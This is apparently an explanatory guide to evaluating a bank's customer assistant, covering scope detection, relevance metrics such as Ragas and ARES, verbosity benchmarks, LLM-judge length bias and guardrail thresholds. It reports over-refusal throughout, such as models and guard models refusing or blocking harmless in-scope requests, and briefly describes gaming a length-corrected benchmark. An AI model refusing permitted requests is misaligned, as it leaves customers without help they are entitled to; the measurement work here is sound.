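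Follow-up messages are another likely source of wrong refusals. A customer who has asked about one of two cards might reasonably type "And the other one?", which is unclear without the earlier messages. The GovTech detector classifies each request on its own, and its developers leave longer conversations to future work. The bank can include the last few messages with each request, but it has to test the detector on such inputs first.

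### OffTopicEval

Many operators have no separate scope detector and rely on the model to follow its system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works, using system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for a human-resources department. It runs each prompt on 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and also tests six closed models in English.

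Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions per language. GPT-5 drafted these questions, and three people had to agree that each one was in scope. Each assistant also received 3,351 off-topic factual exam questions, both plain and disguised. Models refused the disguised questions far less often than the plain ones.

The test's score combines the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts (A) with the share of off-topic questions that it refuses (R). R is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R:

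Score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

The largest Qwen-3 model, with 235 billion parameters, accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions in English. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the disguised ones, so R, the average refusal rate, is (99.32 + 28.70) ÷ 2, or 64.01. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, which is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77. A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero under the harmonic mean, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

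| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
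| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

The test used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The two highest scores also suggest that the best models of 2025 could already do the task.

The score can rank models in the wrong order for a particular operator. Mistral scores higher than Qwen-3, but it refused 27% of in-scope questions. At the bank, it would turn away about 27,000 customers a day, compared with about 950 for Qwen-3. Qwen-3 is weak on disguised requests, but few bank customers are likely to send them. The bank should therefore compare the models' acceptance and refusal rates separately and give more weight to whichever error would do more harm.

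The results also varied by language. Qwen-3's score rose to 81.54 in Chinese and 88.16 in Hindi, mainly because it refused more of the disguised questions. Mistral would serve Hindi speakers worse than English speakers, because it accepted 73% of in-scope questions in English but only 49% or 67% in Hindi. The paper reports both Hindi figures, in two sets of results that don't match.

Having a model reason before it answers didn't reliably raise its score. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 scored 71.6 without reasoning and 34.2 with it, while the 30-billion-parameter version rose from 65.1 to 88.6.

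An early mistake in a conversation can also make later ones more likely. As the human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after it had accepted one disguised question. An operator with a separate scope detector should therefore run it on every request.

### Two reminders that improve refusals

Lei and colleagues also tested two short reminders, adding one or the other after each user message. The first told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt before responding. It raised Llama-3.3's score in English from 53.9 to 95.0 and that of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 from 65.1 to 91.9. The second asked the model to rewrite the request in its shortest form and then respond to that, which raised the same scores to 77.3 and 83.2.

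The reminders helped GPT-5 less because it had less room to improve. Its score rose from 89.0 to 91.9 with the system-prompt reminder and to 92.2 with the rewriting reminder.

With the system-prompt reminder, some models refused more questions they should have answered. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 accepted 37% of in-scope questions in English, down from 74%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97% to 57%, and Mistral fell from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A developer who tested only off-topic questions would have considered all three changes improvements, because the models refused more of those questions too. The bank can easily try both reminders, but before release it should test them on its 500 saved customer messages and count the refusals.

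### How Ragas scores relevance

Once the assistant accepts a permitted request, the bank needs to know whether the reply answers it. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used way to check this without a reference answer. The method was designed for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

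The method works backwards from the answer. An LLM reads the answer alone and writes several questions that it might be answering. Software turns these questions and the customer's real question into embeddings, then measures how similar each generated question is to the real one. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The relevance score is the average:

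Answer relevance = sum of the similarities ÷ number of generated questions

Suppose the assistant tells the customer who asked about the £30 that it was an overdraft fee, charged because the account balance fell below zero on Monday. The LLM might generate three questions from this reply, with the following similarities.

| Generated question | Similarity to the customer's question |
|---|---|
| "Why was I charged £30?" | 0.91 |
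| "What was the £30 charge for?" | 0.89 |
| "When does the bank charge an overdraft fee?" | 0.72 |

The score is (0.91 + 0.89 + 0.72) ÷ 3, or 0.84. A reply about branch opening hours would lead to questions about opening hours, with similarities of perhaps 0.2.

An incomplete reply should lose points too. If the customer had also asked how to get a refund and the reply ignored this, none of the generated questions would mention it, so they would be less similar to the real question. Es and colleagues intend redundant information to lower the score as well. The next section covers padding in otherwise relevant replies.

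The Ragas paper tested the method on 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page, then a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. Two people chose the more relevant answer in each pair, agreeing about 90% of the time and settling the rest by discussion. Ragas gave the higher score to the answer they chose in 78% of pairs. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 90%.

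Ragas did better on faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the source documents support. An LLM splits the answer into statements and checks each against the documents. The resulting scores matched human judgments in 95% of pairs. Es and colleagues attribute the lower figure for relevance largely to the subtle differences between many of the answers. The relevance test also used only incomplete answers, so it doesn't show how well Ragas detects an answer to a different question.

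A newer model doesn't guarantee such close agreement, even on faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other but less closely with the scores from Ragas running on GPT-5.1, where the lowest correlation was just above 0.77.

### Where the Ragas score goes wrong

In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Ragas for the programming language R, using GPT-4o mini, and compared its scores with two people's ratings of 90 answers. There were 30 questions each on an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The two people rated each answer as fully, partly or not relevant, and the researchers converted the Ragas scores to the same scale.

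Ragas's ratings matched people's ratings for 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the source. Both people rated all 60 answers about anatomy and social media as fully relevant, while Ragas marked down nine of them. A detector that rated every answer as fully relevant would have done better, matching both people on all 60. In the *Alice* set, people marked down one or two answers, but mostly not the ones that Ragas marked down.

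If the bank's detector had the same false-alarm rate of nine in 60, it would wrongly flag about 150 of the 1,000 replies in each overnight sample. Staff who read the flagged replies would spend most of their time on good ones.

Correct refusals can also lower the relevance average. Rehman and colleagues explain that the method gives zero to a noncommittal answer such as "I don't know", and a correct refusal to give investment advice could easily get the same score. If 4% of the assistant's replies were correct refusals that scored zero and the rest averaged 0.85, the overall average would be 0.82. It would fall further on a day when more people asked about shares, even if the assistant worked perfectly. The bank should therefore leave refusals out of the relevance average and check separately whether each one was right.

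### ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier to judge relevance instead of using generated questions. An LLM reads the operator's documents and writes questions with good answers. To create bad examples, ARES pairs some questions with answers from unrelated passages and has the LLM write contradictory answers to others. It then fine-tunes a small model on the good and bad examples. The operator also labels about 150 to 300 real examples. ARES uses these to adjust its overall estimate for the classifier's errors, as a later section explains.

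On six public datasets, the ARES classifier judged relevance correctly in 88% of cases on average, compared with 74% for Ragas. A GPT-3.5 judge given a few worked examples averaged 73%, but its accuracy ranged from 60% on one dataset to 96% on another.

Part of the gain may come from ARES and Ragas defining relevance differently. ARES includes contradictory answers among its bad examples and gives the classifier the source passage, so the classifier can learn to reject some answers for being false. The Ragas relevance score, by design, doesn't consider whether an answer is true. Most of the bad answers in this comparison also came from other questions, which makes them easier to spot than the incomplete answers in the Ragas test.

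The classifier also has to suit the material it judges. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one on English questions and used it to rank systems in other languages, but the rank correlation with the correct order was only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A bank with customers who write in Welsh would need Welsh examples and Welsh-speaking staff to label them.

### False answers that score well

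Suppose the assistant tells the customer that the £30 was for a replacement card, when it was an overdraft fee. An LLM that reads only this reply will again generate "Why was I charged £30?" and "What was the £30 charge for?", with the same similarities of 0.91 and 0.89. If the third question is about the price of a replacement card, with a similarity of 0.69, the average is 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the true reply.

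This follows from the definition, because the reply does address the question. Other embedding-based scores can fail in a similar way. *SMILE* (2025) reports that they tend to pass short, on-topic wrong answers. It also describes a case where a GPT-4o judge accepted an incorrect answer, apparently because the answer included a table.

The bank therefore needs its price-list check as well as a relevance score. Combining the two into one grade requires deciding which failure is worse. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), two people at the telecoms company Orange graded answers from 1 to 5, with 1 for an off-topic answer and 2 for a factually incorrect one. A bank might prefer the opposite order, because a customer who asks about a fee and gets the opening hours will notice and ask again, while one who gets a plausible but wrong explanation may believe it.

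Brabant then compared the grades with metrics from four software libraries, including Ragas, on 96 questions. The metrics that checked an answer only against the retrieved passages correlated weakly with people's grades, as Brabant expected, because they had no reference answer.

A metric can correlate strongly with people's grades and still be useless for choosing between versions of an assistant. Brabant gives the hypothetical example of a metric that measures only how easy a question is. It would correlate with the grades because easy questions tend to get better answers, but it would give every version the same score. Brabant therefore recommends testing a metric on answers from at least two systems.

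### Asking an LLM judge directly

The simplest alternative is to show an LLM judge the question and the reply and ask whether the reply answers the question. This did badly in the original Ragas test. When Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score each answer from 0 to 10, it preferred the same answer as people in 52% of pairs, which is about chance. When they asked it to choose between the two answers, it agreed with people in only 40% of pairs. But they used GPT-3.5, which is now far behind current models.

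Newer LLM judges easily detect a completely irrelevant answer. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions from Reddit. Three LLM judges then rated each answer's relevance from 1 to 5, both to its own question and to a randomly chosen one. All three rated the real pairs much higher, and they agreed closely with one another. The judges were not especially large, with between 14 and 34 billion parameters.

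The same judges found little difference between the five models. The models' answers may have been about equally relevant, or the judges may have missed small differences. The bank would face the same uncertainty if two versions of its assistant scored nearly the same.

A judge may do better with a more specific task. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) have an LLM split the question into parts and check whether the answer covers each one. If a customer asks why the bank took £30 and how to get it back, a reply that explains only the fee gets half marks for completeness. On questions with definite answers, these scores correlated with people's ratings of completeness at 0.52, compared with 0.44 for Ragas. On open-ended questions, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.28.

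Both methods used the same LLM in this comparison, so the gain came from the method rather than from a better model. But with the small Llama 3.1 8B, the new method's correlation fell to 0.14 on definite questions and 0.11 on open-ended ones.

Judges can also check whether an answer is correct, but they don't all make the same kind of mistake. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge and human raters used a scale from 0 to 2 to grade answers from a policy assistant for students. For correctness, the judge's average score was 1.44 and the human raters' was 1.24. They agreed on individual answers only slightly more often than by chance, with a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on whether the source documents supported the answer, with a kappa of 0.40.

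The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, was too strict instead. It agreed with people on 88% of answers and caught 97% of those people considered wrong. But it also rejected 15% of the answers people considered right, some because they were accurate but lacked detail. Since one judge was too lenient and the other too strict, the bank can't assume which way its own judge will err.

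The bank uses a direct judge for its overnight sample. It prompts the judge to list everything the customer asked and mark whether the reply answers each item, without considering whether the answer is true. It also instructs the judge to label refusals separately, so they don't count as irrelevant answers.

Before relying on the judge, staff test it on real questions paired with replies from other conversations. It should fail nearly all of these. They then try a harder set, made by deleting one necessary part from each reply, such as the steps for disputing a fee. The judge also has to pass complete replies that staff consider relevant, including short ones. Once the judge is running, staff check the scope detector's result for each refusal the judge has labelled. If the detector classed the request as permitted, they read the conversation to find out why the assistant refused.

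## Detecting verbose answers

Verbosity is length beyond what the request needs, so a word count alone can't measure it. If a customer asks when a bank branch opens, ten words are enough, and an 80-word reply is mostly padding. But 80 words would probably be too few for a customer whose mother has died, who may need 200 words on how to notify the bank, which documents to send and what happens to the account.

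To measure verbosity, the bank has to estimate how long each reply needs to be. Staff can write the shortest good answer in advance, or software can try to shorten a reply and measure how much it can remove.

### YapBench

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts, each with a reference answer that the researchers trimmed until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. Sixty of the prompts are unclear inputs such as "help" or a row of dots, which call for a brief request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions, and 118 ask for one line of code.

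The score for a reply is the number of extra characters, not counting formatting marks:

Excess length = max(0, characters in the reply − characters in the shortest sufficient answer)

For "Who wrote 1984?", the reference answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters and scores 12, the number of extra characters. If the model adds "The novel came out in 1949 and describes a totalitarian state.", the reply grows to 88 characters and scores 75.

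A model's overall score is the average of its median scores in the three categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had medians of 18, 36 and 14, which average to 22.7, the lowest of the 76 scores. Some models have two scores, one with reasoning on and one with it off.

| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
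| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

The overall score can hide large differences between categories. GPT-5 added almost no extra text to factual answers but wrote long replies to unclear inputs, while GPT-4o surrounded a single line of code with explanation.

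Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation between score and release date was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. If there were no trend, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model will be wordier or more concise.

YapBench has no prompts that need a long answer, so a model that was always curt would win. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such prompts. They also don't check whether answers are correct, because they consider the factual and coding prompts trivial for these models. A wrong answer to the Orwell question, such as "Mark Twain", would therefore get the best possible score, zero. They ran every model without a system prompt, whereas the bank can tell its assistant to be brief.

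The bank can use the method in its offline evaluation. Staff write the shortest sufficient reply to each of the simpler messages in the fixed test set, then measure how much longer the model's replies are than these under the old prompt and under the new one.

Borisov and colleagues also calculate the cost of excess length by multiplying the extra tokens by the model's price. Suppose each of the bank's 100,000 daily replies has 45 unnecessary words, or about 60 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, those words cost the bank $60 a day. Customers who read 240 words a minute would together spend about 310 hours a day reading them.

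### ConCISE

Live replies don't come with a reference answer. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, describe a way to manage without one, which they developed at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. An LLM writes three shorter versions of the reply: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant original sentences, and the original text without its unnecessary words. The score compares their lengths with the length of the reply:

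ConCISE = (S + E + P) ÷ (3 × A)

Here A is the number of words in the reply, and S, E and P are the numbers of words in the summary, the selected sentences and the pruned text. A score near 1 means that the LLM found little to remove. (The paper's wording defines S, E and P as the numbers of words removed, but then padded replies would get the higher scores, which contradicts its results.)

The 12-word reply "It was an overdraft fee. You can dispute it in the app." scores 33 ÷ 36, or 0.92, if its three versions have 11, 12 and 10 words. A 60-word reply with the same content scores 60 ÷ 180, or 0.33, if its versions have 20, 24 and 16 words.

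To test the metric, the researchers took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write padded versions of them. Three people rated how concise the answers were. Their ratings correlated with ConCISE scores at 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which LLM did the compressing, but at −0.11 with the scores of an LLM asked to rate conciseness from 0 to 10. ConCISE also matched people's judgments about which of two answers was more concise in 90% to 94% of pairs, compared with 39% for an LLM asked to choose directly.

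This was an easy test because GPT-4o was told to make the padded answers notably longer. A word count might have done just as well, but Ghafari and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison. ConCISE should be more useful for comparing replies to different questions, where a word count is misleading, but the bank would have to test that on its own logs.

The method requires two model calls per reply, although the paper describes it as needing only one. The first call writes the shorter versions, and the second checks that each version keeps the original meaning and all names, dates and places. The bank's overnight sample of 1,000 replies would therefore need 2,000 calls. The method is too slow for a guardrail. The published formula doesn't use the result of the check, so the bank should discard any version that fails it. Otherwise a reply could score as verbose because the LLM had deleted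 something important.

Ghafari and colleagues warn that necessary financial disclosures can look redundant. The bank should therefore list the statements the LLM must not remove, such as deadlines, conditions and legal notices.

### Wordy answers as a sign of uncertainty

Padding can be a clue that the model doesn't know the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any response longer than three words as verbose. Every model gave some verbose responses, and GPT-4o gave them to 29% of questions on average across five datasets. These responses repeated the question, listed several possible answers, added detail or formatting, or stayed vague, as when a model asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items answered "It is very large".

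The researchers scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. This measure favours long responses, but the verbose ones still scored 12 percentage points lower on average. In four models the researchers examined more closely, longer responses were also associated with greater uncertainty, which they estimated from the models' word probabilities or from how much repeated answers varied. Hard questions may cause both the uncertainty and the extra words, so making a model write less won't necessarily make it more accurate.

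Zhang and colleagues also used verbosity to decide when to consult a stronger model. If Mistral 7B gave a verbose answer, they sent the question to GPT-4o. On questions about research papers, 17% of the final answers were verbose, compared with 64% for Mistral alone and 32% for GPT-4o alone.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The bank can still treat a sudden increase in reply length as a reason to look for missing information. For example, if replies about a new savings account are unusually long, the assistant may not have the account's terms.

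### Length bias in LLM judges

Developers often use an LLM judge to compare replies from two versions of an assistant. If the judge rates longer replies higher, each round of testing can make the assistant pad its replies more.

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so length is a reasonable clue to quality, but a judge that relies on it will also reward padding. People also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang analysed votes from a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They found that length influenced the votes more than headings, bold text or lists did. LLMs can learn this preference because developers train them on human choices like these.

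*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) showed how much verbosity can distort a benchmark. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline model beat its own standard answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible.

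Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. They fit a formula to the judge's past choices:

Chance of winning = logistic(M + c × tanh(d ÷ s) + I)

M is the general difference in quality between the two models, and I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is s, and c shows how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less as the gap grows, and the logistic function converts the total into a probability. The researchers then set d to zero and average the result over all instructions.

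Suppose the bank fits this formula to a comparison of two prompts and finds that M is 0.1, c is 0.6 and I is zero. For a message where the new reply is longer by one standard deviation, the formula gives the new prompt a 64% chance of winning. With d set to zero, the chance falls to 52%, so most of the new prompt's apparent advantage came from length.

On AlpacaEval, the correction brought the win rates of the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the website that Li and colleagues studied, from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems, because Chatbot Arena votes also favour longer answers.

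The correction can create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only its best answers at full length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of c reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

A more common problem is that the extra length may be useful. If the new prompt wins because its replies explain how to dispute a fee, the correction may remove credit it deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis can't fully separate length from quality. The bank should look at both the raw and corrected results and use its relevance judge to check whether the shorter replies leave out anything the customer asked for.

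Recent tests differ on how much length bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ordinary pairs of answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs made so that one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with no new facts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer answer minus how often it preferred the shorter one.

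| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Norman and colleagues also tested all five of these judges, so the difference comes from the method rather than the choice of models. Ordinary answers differ in content as well as length, and the content may usually decide the verdict. Length is more likely to matter when two answers have the same content. With only 50 pairs, the small negative scores may be due to chance.

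Soumik also paired complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. The five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so even the judges that tended to reject padded answers weren't simply choosing the shorter one. The bank can run both tests on its own judge, using replies that staff have padded or cut.

### Monitoring length in live traffic

Counting words costs almost nothing, so the bank can do it for all 100,000 replies a day. It sorts the replies by request type, using a small classifier or the tool that the assistant called. For each type it records the median and the 95th percentile, the length that only the longest 5% of replies exceed. Suppose an ordinary month looks like this:

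| Request type | Median (words) | 95th percentile (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 12 | 30 |
| Question about a fee | 45 | 120 |
| Dispute over a fee | 110 | 240 |
| Death of a customer | 190 | 350 |

Without these groups, a day with many fee disputes would raise the overall median even if the assistant's writing hadn't changed. The bank needs both the median and the 95th percentile because they reveal different problems. If the assistant starts every reply with two sentences of thanks, the median will rise. If it occasionally adds a long lecture on budgeting, the median may not change, but the 95th percentile will. Borisov and colleagues recommend reporting high percentiles for this reason.

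The bank keeps the 95th percentiles from the ordinary month as fixed limits. About 5,000 replies a day should exceed them. If it recalculated the limits every day, 5% of replies would always exceed them, however long the replies became.

Each night, the bank sends 50 of the replies over the limits to a conciseness judge based on ConCISE, along with 50 random replies of ordinary length. Some of the long replies will be justified, for example because the customer asked four questions. The ordinary replies can reveal padding that has become so common that it no longer makes a reply unusually long. The bank can also count tool calls for each request type, since looking up the same transactions twice makes the customer wait unnecessarily.

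If the bank decides to shorten the replies, it has to check that customers still get what they need. It can give the shorter replies to a random group of customers and compare how often they and the other customers ask a follow-up question. Suppose 12% of 5,000 customers ask one after the longer replies and 15% of 5,000 after the shorter ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the increase is probably real.

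More follow-up questions don't always mean worse replies. A customer may have a new question, and some customers who get a long, confusing reply may give up without asking anything. Staff should therefore read a sample of the follow-ups and count those in which the customer asks for something the old version would have included.

### When length limits make answers worse

A fixed length limit can remove necessary text. If the bank's software stops every reply at a set number of tokens, some replies will end mid-sentence. If the system prompt sets the limit instead, the model may leave out a condition or a deadline. Given the lengths in the table above, a 100-word limit would affect more than half of replies about fee disputes and hardly any about opening hours.

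A length limit can reduce quality even when it allows exceptions. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a limit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the instruction allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality. Broader tests later found a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

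The limit may not have been the only cause, since Anthropic says it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The model may have been using the text between tool calls to plan its next step, so the limit would have cut some of its reasoning as well as its padding.

The bank can instead give the assistant a typical length for each request type and a list of what the reply must include. Before release, the developers run the new instructions on the 500 saved messages and check whether the replies are shorter and still complete and correct.

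## Setting the threshold at which a guardrail blocks

Most detectors return a score, and the bank has to decide how high it must be before a guardrail acts. A lower threshold catches more failures but also stops more good messages. Good messages vastly outnumber failures, so a detector that rarely made a mistake in tests can still be wrong about most of the live messages it flags.

### Why most flags can be false

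In its developers' tests, the bi-encoder version of the GovTech scope detector had a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 99%. If half the test pairs were off-topic, it wrongly flagged about 10 of every 1,000 on-topic requests, a false-positive rate of about 0.96%.

Suppose 2% of the bank's 100,000 daily requests are off-topic, nearly all of them requests for investment advice. The table shows what the detector would flag at that rate, at the test's off-topic rate of 50%, and at a much lower rate.

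| Share of requests off-topic | Off-topic requests flagged | Permitted requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 480 | 99% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 940 | 67% |
| 0.2% | 190 | 960 | 17% |

The guardrail wrongly blocks almost the same number of customers in the last two rows, but the benefit is very different. It blocks two off-topic requests for each permitted one when 2% of requests are off-topic, but five permitted requests for each off-topic one when only 0.2% are. To reach 90% precision at the 0.2% rate without losing sensitivity, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%.

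### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the guard model that replaced the bank's old toxicity classifier has a default threshold of 0.5. To see whether another threshold would be better, staff need labelled drafts from real traffic. A random sample of 1,000 might contain only one toxic draft, so they use their existing set of 1,000, which includes 100 toxic ones. They plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

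The curve shows which combinations are available, but choosing one also requires the base rate and the cost of each error. Suppose 100 of the day's 100,000 drafts are toxic, and staff estimate that each one that reaches a customer costs the bank £100 in complaints and lost business. Blocking a good draft costs about 50p if the model rewrites it, because of the delay, and £3 if the guardrail hands the customer to a member of staff.

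Daily cost = insults missed × £100 + good drafts blocked × cost of each false alarm

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Insults missed | Good drafts blocked | Daily cost if the model rewrites | Daily cost if staff take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 6% | 4 | 5,994 | £3,400 | £18,400 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 10 | 1,998 | £2,000 | £7,000 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 1% | 20 | 999 | £2,500 | £5,000 |
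| 0.9 | 60% | 0.22% | 40 | 222 | £4,100 | £4,700 |
| No guardrail | – | – | 100 | 0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |

The best threshold is 0.5 if the model rewrites blocked drafts and 0.9 if staff take over, so the bank has to choose the action before the threshold. The base rate of toxic drafts matters just as much. If only 10 drafts a day were toxic, rewriting at a threshold of 0.5 would cost £1,100 a day, more than the £1,000 cost of having no guardrail.

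The costs are guesses, so staff should try other values. With rewriting, 0.5 is still the cheapest of these thresholds if an insult costs £200, and it costs about the same as 0.7 if an insult costs £50.

Operators who can't agree on how to weigh false alarms against missed failures can set a limit on false alarms instead. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, scored 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so at most three of them (under 2%) could raise an alert. This method is simple, but it ignores how many failures the guardrail will miss.

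The bank next runs its guardrail on live traffic for two weeks without blocking anything. At a threshold of 0.5, it should flag about 2,090 drafts a day, of which 90 are insults. If it flags 5,000, live drafts probably differ from the labelled ones, and staff should read a sample before going further. If the numbers are close to what the bank expected, it turns on blocking for 5% of customers and compares their complaints and repeated questions with everyone else's before extending blocking to all customers.

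Once blocking is on, the bank should count the guardrail's blocks separately from the assistant's own refusals. To separate them, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) had the guardrail send a fixed message that the software could recognise exactly. In one test, the guardrail blocked 30 prompts and the model refused another 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% of the refusals. Its share ranged from 0% to 99% across the tests. The bank's assistant already refuses most requests for investment advice because its system prompt forbids giving it, so a combined count would make the scope guardrail look more useful than it is.

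### How often guard models block harmless messages

Like NVIDIA's guard model, other guard models have false-positive rates that vary widely between test sets. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models on requests meant to be harmless. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT. XSTest and OR-Bench use alarming-sounding questions to test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The table shows the share of requests that each of three models flagged.

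| Guard model | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.4% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.2% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.6% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 8.6% |

At its first two rates, Qwen3Guard-Gen would block about 430 or 13,000 of the bank's requests a day. Some of the WildChat flags may be correct, since Lin and colleagues don't explain how they removed harmful messages from that dataset. The two over-refusal tests also rank the models differently.

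The same three models flagged far fewer of the WildChat replies, between 1.4% and 4.2%. A reply often shows that an alarming question was innocent. The bank could therefore check draft replies for investment advice instead of checking requests, though it would pay to generate replies that it discards.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guard models on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Individual models let through between 28% and 98% of the prompts. The largest ShieldGemma let through the most, but at the same threshold it also missed many harmful messages in other tests, so a high pass rate alone isn't a reason to choose a model.

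In another test, 250 safe replies were attached first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the replies 42 percentage points more often with the unsafe prompt, and WildGuard 31 points more often. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging replies, showed no change. Because the bank gives its detector the customer's message along with the draft, it should check whether the detector blocks helpful answers when the customer quotes a threat.

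Training on borderline examples can reduce these errors. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) collected Chinese questions about law and compliance, many of which mention crimes for legitimate reasons. Before training on such questions, a small guard model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless ones (36%). Afterwards it flagged one, but its accuracy on a broader safety test fell from 60% to 57%. Adding general examples to the training raised that accuracy to 65%, although the model still flagged 20% of that test's safe questions.

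### What small tests can prove

One false alarm in 238 is a rate of 0.42%, but Chen gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07% to 2.34%. For the bank, that range could mean 70 to 2,340 wrongly blocked requests a day. In a live test of a two-stage version, Chen reports a false-positive rate of 0.00%, based on only 48 harmless requests.

When a test finds no errors, a useful approximation for the highest plausible rate is:

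Upper 95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of harmless items tested

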